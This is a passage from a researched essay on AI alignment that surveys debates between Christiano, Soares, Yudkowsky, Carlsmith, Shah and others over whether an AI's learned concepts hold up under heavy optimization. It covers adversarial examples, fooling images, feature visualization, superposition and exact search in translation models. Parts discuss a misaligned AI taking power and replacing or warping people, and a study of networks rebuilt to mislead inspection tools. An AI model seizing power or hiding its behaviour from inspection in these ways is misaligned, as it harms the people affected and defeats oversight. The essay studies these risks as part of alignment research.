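Christiano used cows to explain the kind of slight preference he had in mind, in comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. People have tastes in how cows look, and "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" might satisfy those tastes better than real cows. But people also care a little about whether real cows get what they want. Christiano calls this kindness, meaning care for the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. Replacing a cow with something more cow-like does nothing for the cow, so an AI with this kind of preference would gain nothing by replacing people with objects that score higher as human.

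Christiano thought that humanity as a whole would spend well over a millionth of its resources on such kindness. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 percent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only clear example so far of highly intelligent minds, and he found it strange to be so sure that AIs would have a million times less of something humans have. One objection is that every species might mistake its own quirks for common traits. He answered that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind, so people would ask the question even if they weren't kind themselves.

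Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a long list of accidents in human history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion, because if many separate causes each add some kindness, other minds will probably have some causes of their own. AIs, for example, learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and are trained in settings where kindness to people is usually an advantage. But he found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. He agreed that if kindness were often a serious disadvantage in that training, the training would eventually remove it.

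Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences "in precisely the right way". He doubted that even humans care about weaker creatures in that way. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could instead spend the money on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. His other preferences would interfere, and he and Yudkowsky expect an AI's other preferences to do the same.

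Christiano answered that ordinary kind people consult the creatures they are trying to help, and try something else if the creatures strongly dislike the proposed help. They would learn that the creatures did not want to be murdered, and so would not murder them. He thought some utilitarians might impose an improvement that its recipients considered as bad as death, but most people would not. Avoiding such an outcome did not seem to him to require a rare and exact form of caring.

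Soares had in mind a case in which nobody objects. Creatures with inconsistent preferences might endorse every step of a change and still reach an outcome they would have rejected if they had foreseen it. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who might commit themselves permanently if they could. To prevent this, a helper would have to work out what the creatures would want after careful reflection and act on that. Soares thought an AI was much less likely to care about this than to care, in some sense, about satisfying preferences.

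Christiano thought this changed the question. The original question was whether a slightly kind AI would do something that people regard as no better than killing them. He said that respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy, which doesn't require a theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant added that a helper afraid of ruining weaker creatures could leave them alone, and could also care about how they would want to do their own reflecting.

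After the exchange, Soares was more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep the people already alive and warp them, and he thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. But he still thought that doing right by people in an intuitively reasonable way was a much less natural motive than granting their wishes within a budget. Christiano himself put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

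If an AI had the kind of preference Christiano describes, a strange maximum would not imply a world of degenerate objects, because the AI would consult the people already alive, and they could refuse to be replaced by anything, however high it scored. Searching for a detector's highest score can't show whether an AI has such a preference, because the search involves no one who could refuse. But Christiano's evidence that AIs would have it comes mainly from one species and from a resemblance between two kinds of training. Consultation also does little about the gradual changes that worried Soares, since the people affected would have agreed to each one.

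### Good enough for the cases that come up

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, questions how accurate a learned concept needs to be. In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he agrees that adversarial examples show image classifiers work in somewhat inhuman ways. But classifiers can be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike their training data. A classifier of cat pictures does not have to match human judgment on every possible picture, and people would not all agree about every picture anyway. Similarly, an AI with strange motives might be safe enough if those motives led it to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually met.

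He thinks current systems give this some support, because fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He also thinks people who worry about alignment often treat an AI's strange behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat its good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

Carlsmith limits this tolerance to some kinds of AI. He accepts that if an AI optimizes the distant future very hard for values that are not exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards, at least unless the AI also gives some real weight to values that are. He wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. Their most important motives would apply to their own actions, much as an honest person refuses to lie without calculating how to maximize honesty in the universe.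 A somewhat inhuman concept of a power grab could be good enough for that purpose, provided it covered the opportunities that actually arose.

Even so, he warns that alien motives make it harder for people to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives to stop AIs more intelligent than people from taking power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but he shares their alarm at having to try and wants people to rely on it only briefly, if at all.

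Carlsmith's argument therefore supports the hope that an AI would never become able to build almost anything it likes, as the five-step argument assumes it can. It is less reassuring about an AI that already has that power and a slight preference for people. People choose the pictures that a classifier ordinarily labels, and they can usually correct its mistakes. An AI with that much power would largely choose for itself which cases to apply its concept of a human to, and people might be unable to undo its mistakes.

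## The case that better-trained models will pass the test

Learned concepts may not always have strange maxima. Some researchers suspect that today's networks have them because they are small and were trained on narrow collections of labelled photographs. Larger networks with richer training might score real cats and real people highest.

A comparison with human eyesight makes it plausible that better-trained models will pass the test. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis's LessWrong essay, treated vision as video at 60 frames per second. Ten years of looking around for twelve hours a day comes to nearly 9.5 billion frames, compared with about 10 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers. The commenter also guessed that the human visual cortex has around 50 trillion connections, 2,500 times the number of adjustable values in a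 very large image network.

### Two predictions from 2018

Yudkowsky and Christiano stated opposing expectations in a 2018 exchange that the essay quotes. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. These are inputs that are absent from the training data and look typical of it, but receive labels people would reject. He said he would recommend giving $1 billion to Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, if Goodfellow could make good use of it. But he did not expect anyone to have a competitive method without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" by the time people were trying to build human-level AI from machine learning, and he thought no amount of computing power the universe could supply would be enough by itself.

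He also doubted that a stronger training procedure would help. He thought anything powerful enough to reproduce human judgment faithfully from labelled examples would be too powerful for people to assume it had no aims of its own.

Christiano guessed that judging every altered version of a photograph correctly takes a bigger network, and so more data, than judging most of them correctly. He thought that with a big enough network and enough data, adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs altered to mislead it, would probably produce a network that such alterations could not fool. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

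If Christiano is right, then as researchers scale up adversarially trained networks, they should need to alter an image more and more to change its label, until the alterations also change what people see. Yudkowsky's view implies that bigger networks may withstand the attacks used in their training, but that a stronger search will keep finding new errors. Both forecasts could come true, because Christiano's covers altered natural images and Yudkowsky's covers any input that a powerful intelligence could find.

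Yudkowsky's forecast has a deadline and has held so far. Fort and Whitaker wrote in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) that researchers had made networks more robust on small datasets but that no solution had emerged at scale. By then several companies had spent years openly trying to build human-level AI. Christiano's forecast is harder to refute because he did not say how much capacity and data would be enough. The trend would be better evidence than any single failure, because steady improvement as models grow would favour Christiano and a plateau would favour Yudkowsky.

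### Trees and values

Rohin Shah and John Wentworth, two alignment researchers, argued about richer data in the comments on a 2019 post by Grace. Wentworth pointed out that "close to human values" has no fixed meaning, since two things that people consider similar may be far apart in a network's internal representation. Shah answered that machine learning seems very good at learning which things are similar. He blamed adversarial examples on image datasets, which he thought were not rich enough to teach human concepts. Networks trained on them therefore learn concepts that predict the labels but are not about things people care about, in his view.

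Shah proposed that the learner see things in many more conditions, touch them, perhaps hear them, and act on the world and observe the results. He expected that with enough of this experience, though he did not know how much, it would no longer be fooled by partly hidden objects or by a baseball pasted onto a picture of the ocean. He predicted that vision models trained on richer data would have approximately the human concept of a tree, though presumably not of a Christmas tree.

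This kind of experience would rule out many degenerate objects that a photograph classifier labels as people. A patterned card, for example, does not feel like a person or answer questions. But each extra sense also gives a search more features to vary, so richer experience does not guarantee that the object with the highest overall score is a person.

Wentworth accepted the prediction about trees but did not extend it to values, because nobody knows what values are or how to define them formally. He also said that nobody could verify that a network's learned version of a human concept would hold up in new situations and under heavy optimization. Shah replied that he was predicting what would happen, not claiming that anyone could guarantee it. Wentworth thought this made the prediction useless for safety. He compared relying on it to building the world's largest bridge based on the track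 record of earlier bridges, without running simulations. Another participant objected that the goal is to save the world, and that verification is only one means of doing so.

Running the cat test on trees could provide part of the check Wentworth wanted, although a good result would cover only the searches researchers had tried. Even this partial check is difficult for human flourishing, because people can't judge a whole future at a glance.

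Shah's optimism also depended on continued learning. He agreed that freezing what an agent had learned about values and then increasing its capabilities was reasonably likely to turn out badly. He wanted AIs to try to help people, as a personal assistant does, rather than guess at human values and optimize the guess. An AI with a slight, settled preference and the power to rebuild the world would be close to the frozen case.

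### When more examples stop helping

Davis accepts Grace's point about noses but, like Soares's defenders, he worries about using a learned score to guide a huge search. He thinks how robust machine learning can be may be a key crux, a question whose answer should change people's minds about where AI is heading.

He discusses two explanations of adversarial examples. The first is that networks use patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network entirely on altered pictures with the wrong labels. For example, a bird altered so that a network would classify it as a bicycle was labeled "bicycle". The trained network then did well on ordinary photographs, so the hidden patterns must have carried real information. If this is the whole explanation, the training procedure worked but the training examples didn't convey which patterns people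 care about, and better data could correct that.

The second explanation comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones, but most axes of its decision boundary were still the wrong length.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In 500 dimensions, let the network compute

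q(x) = w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀²

and call a point "inner" if q is below 1 and "outer" if it is above. If every weight lies between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.59 and 1, the network classifies every point on both spheres correctly. Suppose that training instead sets half of the weights to 0.4 and half to 1.2, so that all of them are wrong. A random point spreads its length over all the dimensions and the errors cancel. On the inner sphere q comes to about 0.8 and on the outer sphere to about 1.35, both correct, and the network misclassifies fewer than one random point in a quadrillion. But a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along a dimension with weight 1.2 has q = 1.2, and the network calls it outer.

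A search for errors easily finds such a point, but random training examples will almost never include one. Ordinary data can therefore stop correcting a network long before the network is right. This may be why Christiano's forecast relied on adversarial training as well as data.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis leans towards Christiano's view. He was impressed by a study in which image alterations designed to fool adversarially trained networks also changed what people saw in brief glimpses. To his "inexpert eyes", this suggested that better, perhaps more resource-intensive, methods could remove the squiggles.

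One commenter replied that adversarial training requires a list of what the attacker may do and a supply of correct answers. Researchers can assume that a small change to a photograph leaves the right label the same, but they have no similar assumption for judging how good a radically new arrangement of the world would be. Asking people about each case would be slow, and people may have adversarial examples of their own. Another commenter doubted that many important categories have boundaries a network could learn robustly, since a tiny change to a business plan can turn success into failure. Human flourishing could plausibly be similarly sensitive to small changes.

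Davis returned to the subject after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, in a discussion with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. One of the staff had compared training to the evolution of tigers. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can hardly tell orange from green, so the color didn't hurt the tigers' hunting, even though people see it easily. By the same reasoning, an AI could vary in ways that the tests during training didn't check.

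Davis answered that this neglects how strongly training favours simple functions. He cited evidence that separate training runs reach closely connected solutions, and that networks trained on different data can reuse one another's internal representations. He still called robust image classification unsolved and worried about optimizing too hard against a learned representation. His evidence suggests that researchers can study the results of training in advance, but networks that resemble one another may also share a strange maximum. Carter and colleagues also found limits to the resemblance with their stripped-down photographs.

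### A rehearsal for alignment

Stanislav Fort, the first author of *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, had earlier described robust vision as a small version of the alignment problem in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (Fort, 2024). In both cases, he observes, people are trying to give a machine a function they can use but cannot write down. Robust vision is more limited and probably much easier, so he thinks researchers will have to solve it on the way to aligning general AI.

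He says larger networks and datasets improve accuracy, tolerance of random noise and handling of uncertainty. But he does not expect scale alone to be enough, because harmful inputs can be extremely rare and still very numerous. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ misled a network, random testing would never find one, yet about 10³⁶¹⁵⁰⁰ would exist.

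Fort is also more sceptical than Davis about adversarial training, which he calls brute force because it removes mistakes one by one. He prefers a design inspired by biology that processes an image at several resolutions, and claims that it is at least as robust as the best earlier methods while using 100 to 1,000 times less computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested that claim. In 2025, Fort published a note alleging implementation errors in recent attacks on designs of this type.

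The history of the field gives little reason to expect an easy solution. Fort quotes Nicholas Carlini, a prominent researcher on adversarial attacks, who told an AI safety workshop in 2024 that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere". *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) warns that another decade may not bring meaningful progress either. Researchers struggled even with the simple early problems, such as resisting a change of at most 8/255 in each pixel. But these failures mostly involve attackers, so they are only indirect evidence about the cat test.

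Fort and Whitaker come closer to the cat test. They searched for images that matched a caption according to CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. Searching over pixels directly produced noise. They then built each image as a sum of layers of increasing resolution, from a single pixel to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. After 100 steps they had recognisable volcanoes and winter nights in Cambridge. They conclude that adversarial examples may come from searches that ignore the structure of natural images rather than from a fundamental limitation of the networks.

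CLIP evidently contains a lot of information about how volcanoes look. But Fort and Whitaker changed the search and left the network's scores as they were. Noise can match a caption almost perfectly, so an AI that cared only about the score would have no reason to prefer the volcano. Their improved search also tended to produce pictures with the caption's content spelled out in them, and they had to penalise lettering to prevent this.

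### A real instance at the top

A network that resists small alterations may still give its highest score to a strange image. The networks that encouraged Davis were adversarially trained on alterations of size 10 at most, on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. This training shapes a network's scores for images near photographs, but the highest-scoring image may be far from any photograph.

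The two spheres show the difference exactly. Suppose better training sets every weight to 0.8. The network now classifies every point on both spheres correctly, so neither sphere contains an adversarial example. But the network is most confident that a point is "inner" where q is lowest, which is at the centre (q = 0), and the centre is on neither sphere.

Supporters of better training therefore need evidence from a search that can start and end anywhere and has no built-in preference for natural images. As networks improve, the highest-scoring "cat" this search finds should look more like a cat, and eventually be a picture of one.

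## What maximizing an image classifier produces

Researchers were looking for the images that classifiers score highest years before anyone proposed the cat test. They wanted to see what a network had learned, and they expected a very high-scoring image to show it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, believed they were the first to do this with a classifier trained on ImageNet. Their network had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs, and its first guess was wrong for 39.7 percent of new ones, a respectable result at the time. They started from a blank image and used gradient ascent to look for the image I that maximized

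S(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S(I) is the score for the chosen category, ‖I‖² measures how much the pixels differ from the average training photograph, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the image. The resulting pictures contained recognisable fragments, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, sometimes repeated across the whole image.

Simonyan and his colleagues maximized a category's score rather than the classifier's confidence in it, because a search can raise confidence in one category just by lowering the scores of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one image scores 5 for "cat" and −10 for each of the other 999 categories, while a second scores 20 for "cat" and 12 for each of the others. The second image has far more evidence of a cat in it, but the first gets 99.97 percent confidence and the second only about 75 percent. The "most cat-like image" could therefore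 mean the one with the highest score or the one with the highest confidence. An AI that preferred whatever got the highest confidence for "human" could be satisfied by an object that had little in common with a person, as long as it had even less in common with anything else.

### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues evolved their fooling images with a program that kept, for each category, the image to which the classifier had given the highest confidence so far. The program repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random, and replaced the stored image in any category where the new version received higher confidence.

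In some runs the program stored every pixel as a separate number and started from random noise. One target was a recogniser of handwritten digits with an error rate below 1 percent. Within 50 generations, every run had produced meaningless images that the recogniser labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59 percent, although for 45 of the 1,000 categories the search reached 99 percent with pictures resembling coloured television static.

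Other runs used small formulas that turned a pixel's position into a colour, which favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence was 88.11 percent, about the same as for real photographs. The pictures were tidy abstract patterns with some features of the category. The "starfish" had orange on blue, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons.

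This version comes close to a fair cat test, because the search could have produced recognisable pictures. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had used the same kind of formula to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could identify. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for similar pictures, but an image needed only the features that set a category apart to score highly, and the search found images made of little else. Repeating those features also helped, since confidence often fell slightly when the researchers removed some of the copies. If a detector of people behaved the same way, it would give a higher score to an image with extra eyes.

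They also ran gradient ascent until the confidence reached 99.99 percent, and again got mostly unrecognisable images. Adding a penalty like Simonyan's made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

The networks shared some errors but not others. Two copies of AlexNet trained from different random starts gave the same label to about 64 percent of each other's fooling images, but both were at least 99 percent confident on only about 6 percent. A search against the average of three networks with different designs still found images with at least 90 percent average confidence for 231 categories.

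Nguyen and colleagues then tried training networks to recognise fooling images as a separate category. Fifteen rounds of this did nothing to protect the digit recogniser. With ImageNet, a single round cut the network's median confidence in fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new category. It had learned to detect the style of images made with these formulas, so the improvement may not carry over to a search that generates images another way.

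### Dumbbells with arms

In *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka also began with random noise and adjusted it towards categories such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required the image to share some statistical properties of photographs, such as neighbouring pixels with related values.

With that constraint, the category "dumbbell" produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The network had learned to count the arm as part of the object, and the researchers guessed that its training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Requiring more realism would not correct this mistake, since a photograph of an arm lifting a dumbbell is realistic. A detector trained on photographs of people could similarly count clothes or furniture as part of a person.

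The same post introduced the pictures that became famous as DeepDream, the name under which Google later released the code (Olah and Satyanarayan 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*). To make them, the program starts with an ordinary photograph and amplifies whatever one chosen layer of the network already responds to. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one on each pass until a detailed bird appears. The network had been trained mostly on images of animals, so skies filled with hybrids such as a "Pig-Snail" and a "Dog-Fish".

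DeepDream pictures are poor evidence about the cat test, although people in the debate often mention them. The program does not search for the best example of any category, and the starting photograph strongly affects the result. For example, towers and pagodas tend to appear on horizons, and birds and insects tend to appear in leaves.

### From noise to a recognisable picture

By 2017 researchers had many ways of making such images look better. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, arranged them by how tightly they constrain the search, from no constraint at all to simply picking real photographs out of the training data. Many of them amount to maximizing

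s(x) − λR(x)

where s(x) is the score, R(x) measures how unnatural the image looks, and λ is the weight on looking natural. R is the image prior.

When λ is zero, the search produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns, however carefully the researcher tunes the step size. If it runs for long enough, traces of what the network ordinarily detects also appear, but the patterns dominate. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why, but they thought part of the cause was that these networks shrink an image as they process it, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Fort and Whitaker's direct search over pixels with CLIP, a newer model, also ended in noise.

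The simplest ways to suppress the fine noise are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or to blur the image slightly after every step. Both also suppress sharp edges, which real objects have.

Another constraint is to shift the image randomly. Before each step, the program moves, rotates and rescales the image slightly, by up to 16 pixels and 5 degrees in most of the article's own pictures, so a pattern that scores well only in one exact position loses its advantage. This constraint is less artificial than blurring, because a camera rarely captures a physical object from exactly the same position twice. An AI that built objects and judged them by sight would face a similar constraint. But meeting it does not guarantee that an object is what the classifier labels it. Zhou and Firestone mention objects that people can manufacture and that a classifier mislabels from several viewpoints.

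Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust broad and fine patterns across the image on an equal footing, rather than adjust each pixel separately. This changes the route the search takes but not which images score highest. It still seemed to reduce the noise when every other constraint was off. The researchers could not tell whether both methods would reach the same images given enough steps, because the results kept improving however long the search ran. The published pictures therefore show where a search stopped, which may be well short of the true maximum.

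A learned prior is the tightest constraint short of using real photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator trained to draw pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. Their program adjusted the generator's input numbers rather than the pixels, keeping each number within a range based on real photographs. The resulting candles, lipsticks and table lamps looked almost real, though the researchers had tried many settings and kept those that gave the best pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated a unit, one of the classifier's small internal components.

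Some invented numbers show why a recognisable picture is such weak evidence about the maximum. Suppose a patch of noise has a score of 60 and an unnaturalness of 100, while a picture of a banana has a score of 40 and an unnaturalness of 10. If λ, the weight on unnaturalness, is 0.1, the noise wins by 50 to 39. If λ is 0.3, the banana wins by 37 to 30. The classifier scores the noise higher in both cases, so a researcher who publishes the banana is reporting the best image after a penalty that did not come from the classifier.

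But the classifier also affects the picture. The 2016 team trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 spoiled ones. The spoiled photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one classifier, had their colours swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator then drew jumbled, miscoloured or blurry objects for the spoiled categories, and often drew normal-looking ones for the rest. The classifiers had evidently learned about shape, colour and sharpness. This supports Grace's claim that learned concepts keep the important parts, but it does not show that a real candle would score higher than every image the generator cannot draw.

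There is less evidence about people. ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories have no general category for "person", so none of these experiments maximized a "person" score. The 2016 team also examined units inside the network, and the faces of humans and other animals were among the things their method drew badly.

### How little a maximum reveals

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether even the recognisable pictures show how a network handles ordinary photographs. They fed pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method back into the classifier and compared the activity in each layer with the activity that real photographs of the same category caused. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different categories, such as a cat and a pizza. The pictures scored close to 0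 for roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

They also rebuilt networks so that maximizing a unit would give a misleading picture of what it responds to. One added circuit detected whether an input was a photograph or an artificial image, and switched a unit's behaviour accordingly. A unit for feathers still responded to feathers in photographs, but maximizing it could produce a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the final layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In a network of another design, they made all 512 units of one layer yield nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. This second method depended on the fact that artificial images usually activate a unit in an ordinary network much more strongly than any photograph does.

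Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a circuit by accident. Still, the rebuilt networks demonstrate Yudkowsky's point about finite examples, since the maximum could be nearly anything despite almost perfect agreement on photographs. The gap between photographs and artificial images is more worrying for the optimists, because it appears in networks that nobody has tampered with.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points, and its value at each, is not enough to reliably predict its value anywhere else, or even whether that value is nearer the maximum or the minimum, unless one already knows a great deal more about the function. A monstrous maximum is therefore compatible with sound judgments about every person who has ever lived. That is roughly what Grace's defenders and Carlsmith need, provided the AI applies its concept to people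 who exist rather than searching for the maximum.

### Why the maxima look strange

One explanation is that the strange patterns are real evidence that people overlook. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as anything that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry it looks, scaled to average zero. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

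E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

which means that it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change δ to each image. Ordinary training rewards the first property and ignores the second. A tail and a faint texture are equally good to a classifier if they predict "cat" equally well.

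Davis cites their experiment with wrongly labelled pictures, which isolated the faint features. In one version, they chose the new labels at random, so the visible content carried almost no information about the labels and a network had to learn almost entirely from the slight alterations.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly hard to mislead, so the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers came at least partly from their training data.

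Ilyas and colleagues studied small alterations to images, but their account extends naturally to images that maximize a category's score. A search for a high score strengthens every feature that counts towards the category, and it does not favour ears over a texture that adds just as much. They also point out that priors which make a network's images readable hide features that the network uses. They do not claim to have explained every error. Another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, had constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful hidden features.

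Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, may explain why the patterns look like noise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed in more features per dimension, but treated it as uncertain whether this holds for real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples.

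In this picture, each feature is a direction inside the network. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating feature i with strength aᵢ also adds a little to any feature j that overlaps with it:

aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩

The term in angle brackets measures how much the two directions overlap. Networks can cancel small amounts of the interference this causes by subtracting a constant, as long as only a few features are active at once.

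Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a "face" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features, and that the network subtracts 0.2 from the total. A photograph of a street that fully activates three of the unrelated features adds 0.15, which the subtraction cancels. A real face adds 1 and scores 0.8. An image with all 100 unrelated features at half strength adds 2.5 and scores 2.3, nearly three times as high as the face. To a person it would look like a faint mixture of everything. Adding a real face to the mixture raises the score to 3.3, so the highest-scoring image would contain a face obscured by the other features. Olah and colleagues saw something similar when they ran an unconstrained search for a long time.

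Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks were generally easier to mislead when their features overlapped more, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly, by how well another network could break the activity down into separate features. This worked better for versions that resisted attack. They could not directly change the overlap in a real network, so they could not show that it causes errors there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links overlap to errors, using toy models and public datasets.

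The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the trouble is that the data contain predictive patterns people don't notice, better data should help. If the trouble is overlap, a network has to give up some capacity to become more reliable. That would fit Christiano's guess that judging every altered photograph correctly takes a bigger network.

### Guessing the machine's label

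People can partly predict how a machine labels these patterns. Zhou and Firestone showed 200 volunteers 48 of the formula-drawn fooling images and asked which of two labels a machine had given each one. The other label came from another image in the set. The volunteers picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and they picked it more often than not for 45 of the 48 images.

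The agreement went beyond obvious colours. When the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob labelled "bagel", volunteers still did better than chance on 71 percent of the images. With all 48 labels on the screen, the machine's label was among the volunteers' five most popular answers for 63 percent of the images, against about 10 percent by chance. They did about as well when the researchers asked what label they would pick themselves, without mentioning a machine.

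People could partly identify even the images that looked like television static. Another 200 people saw eight of these images together, with real photographs of each category to help, and matched them to labels. They picked each image for its correct label more often than chance would predict, and for six of the eight labels the most popular choice was correct. Looking very closely sometimes reveals a small object near the middle of the static.

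*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects these results with those of Ilyas and colleagues and concludes that the features behind such errors are not just accidents of a particular training set. People may miss these features because human eyesight isn't acute enough, or because they are spread too thinly across an image. On this view, a fooling image exaggerates some of the real evidence for its label.

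But the volunteers had to choose one of the answers on the screen, which never included "none of these". A volunteer could prefer "bagel" to "pretzel" for a golden blob without accepting that the blob was a bagel. If the same holds for people, the object that scores highest as human might be a degenerate caricature whose label anyone could guess. Hibbard's critics never supposed that a molecular smiley-face would be hard to recognise as a smile.

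## Whether generative models escape the problem

Unlike a classifier, which only has to tell categories apart, a generative model has to produce whole examples. One of Grace's defenders in the 2022 discussion claimed that modern face generators therefore don't have the problem Soares described, however hard anyone optimizes their output. The good faces they produce don't establish this, because a generator normally draws a typical example, which can be very different from the example it makes most probable.

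### Where the samples are

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each number comes independently from a standard Gaussian, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that 0 stands for mid-grey. The most probable image is then a plain grey square, but samples look like coloured static. Each number adds 1 on average to the squared distance from the grey square, so a typical sample lies √150,528 ≈ 388 units away, and nearly all samples fall between 385 and 391.

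Probability density is the chance of landing in a tiny region divided by the region's size. It is about 10³²⁶⁸⁷ times higher at the grey square than at a typical sample. Samples still land far from the square because there is so much more space farther out. In this many dimensions, doubling the distance from the centre multiplies the volume by 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸.

This model is accurate, since the static does follow the bell curves. So an odd-looking peak does not prove that a network has learned a category badly, and a network that produces good samples may still have an odd peak.

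### The most probable text

A translation system assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities. Systems usually look for a probable translation using beam search, which builds several candidates word by word and keeps only the best few at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the most probable translation with certainty. Each added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so their program could abandon an unfinished translation once its probability fell below that of the best finished one found so far.

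Stahlberg and Byrne ran the exact search on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of them. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, while a beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. The beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences, and those misses kept its output usable. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

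The most probable output of a system that translates well can be an empty translation. Suppose the system gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of one half, so the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. If it also gives a probability of one in a thousand to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is about a thousand times more probable than the good one. Sampling from the system would still produce the empty translation only about once in a thousand attempts, because the rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of longer translations.

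Other restrictions on the search showed that the problem was length. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence, many results were still only 30 to 50 percent as long. But when they fixed the length at that of the human translation, on about half of the test sentences, exact search scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search with no fixed length. This result favours the optimists, because the most probable translation was a good one once its length was fixed. But the researchers had to identify the flaw first, and a wrong length is far easier to detect than a flaw in a learned concept of a person.

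A larger, carefully tuned system gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8 percent of the sentences, about half the basic system's rate. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) still described the problem as common two years later.

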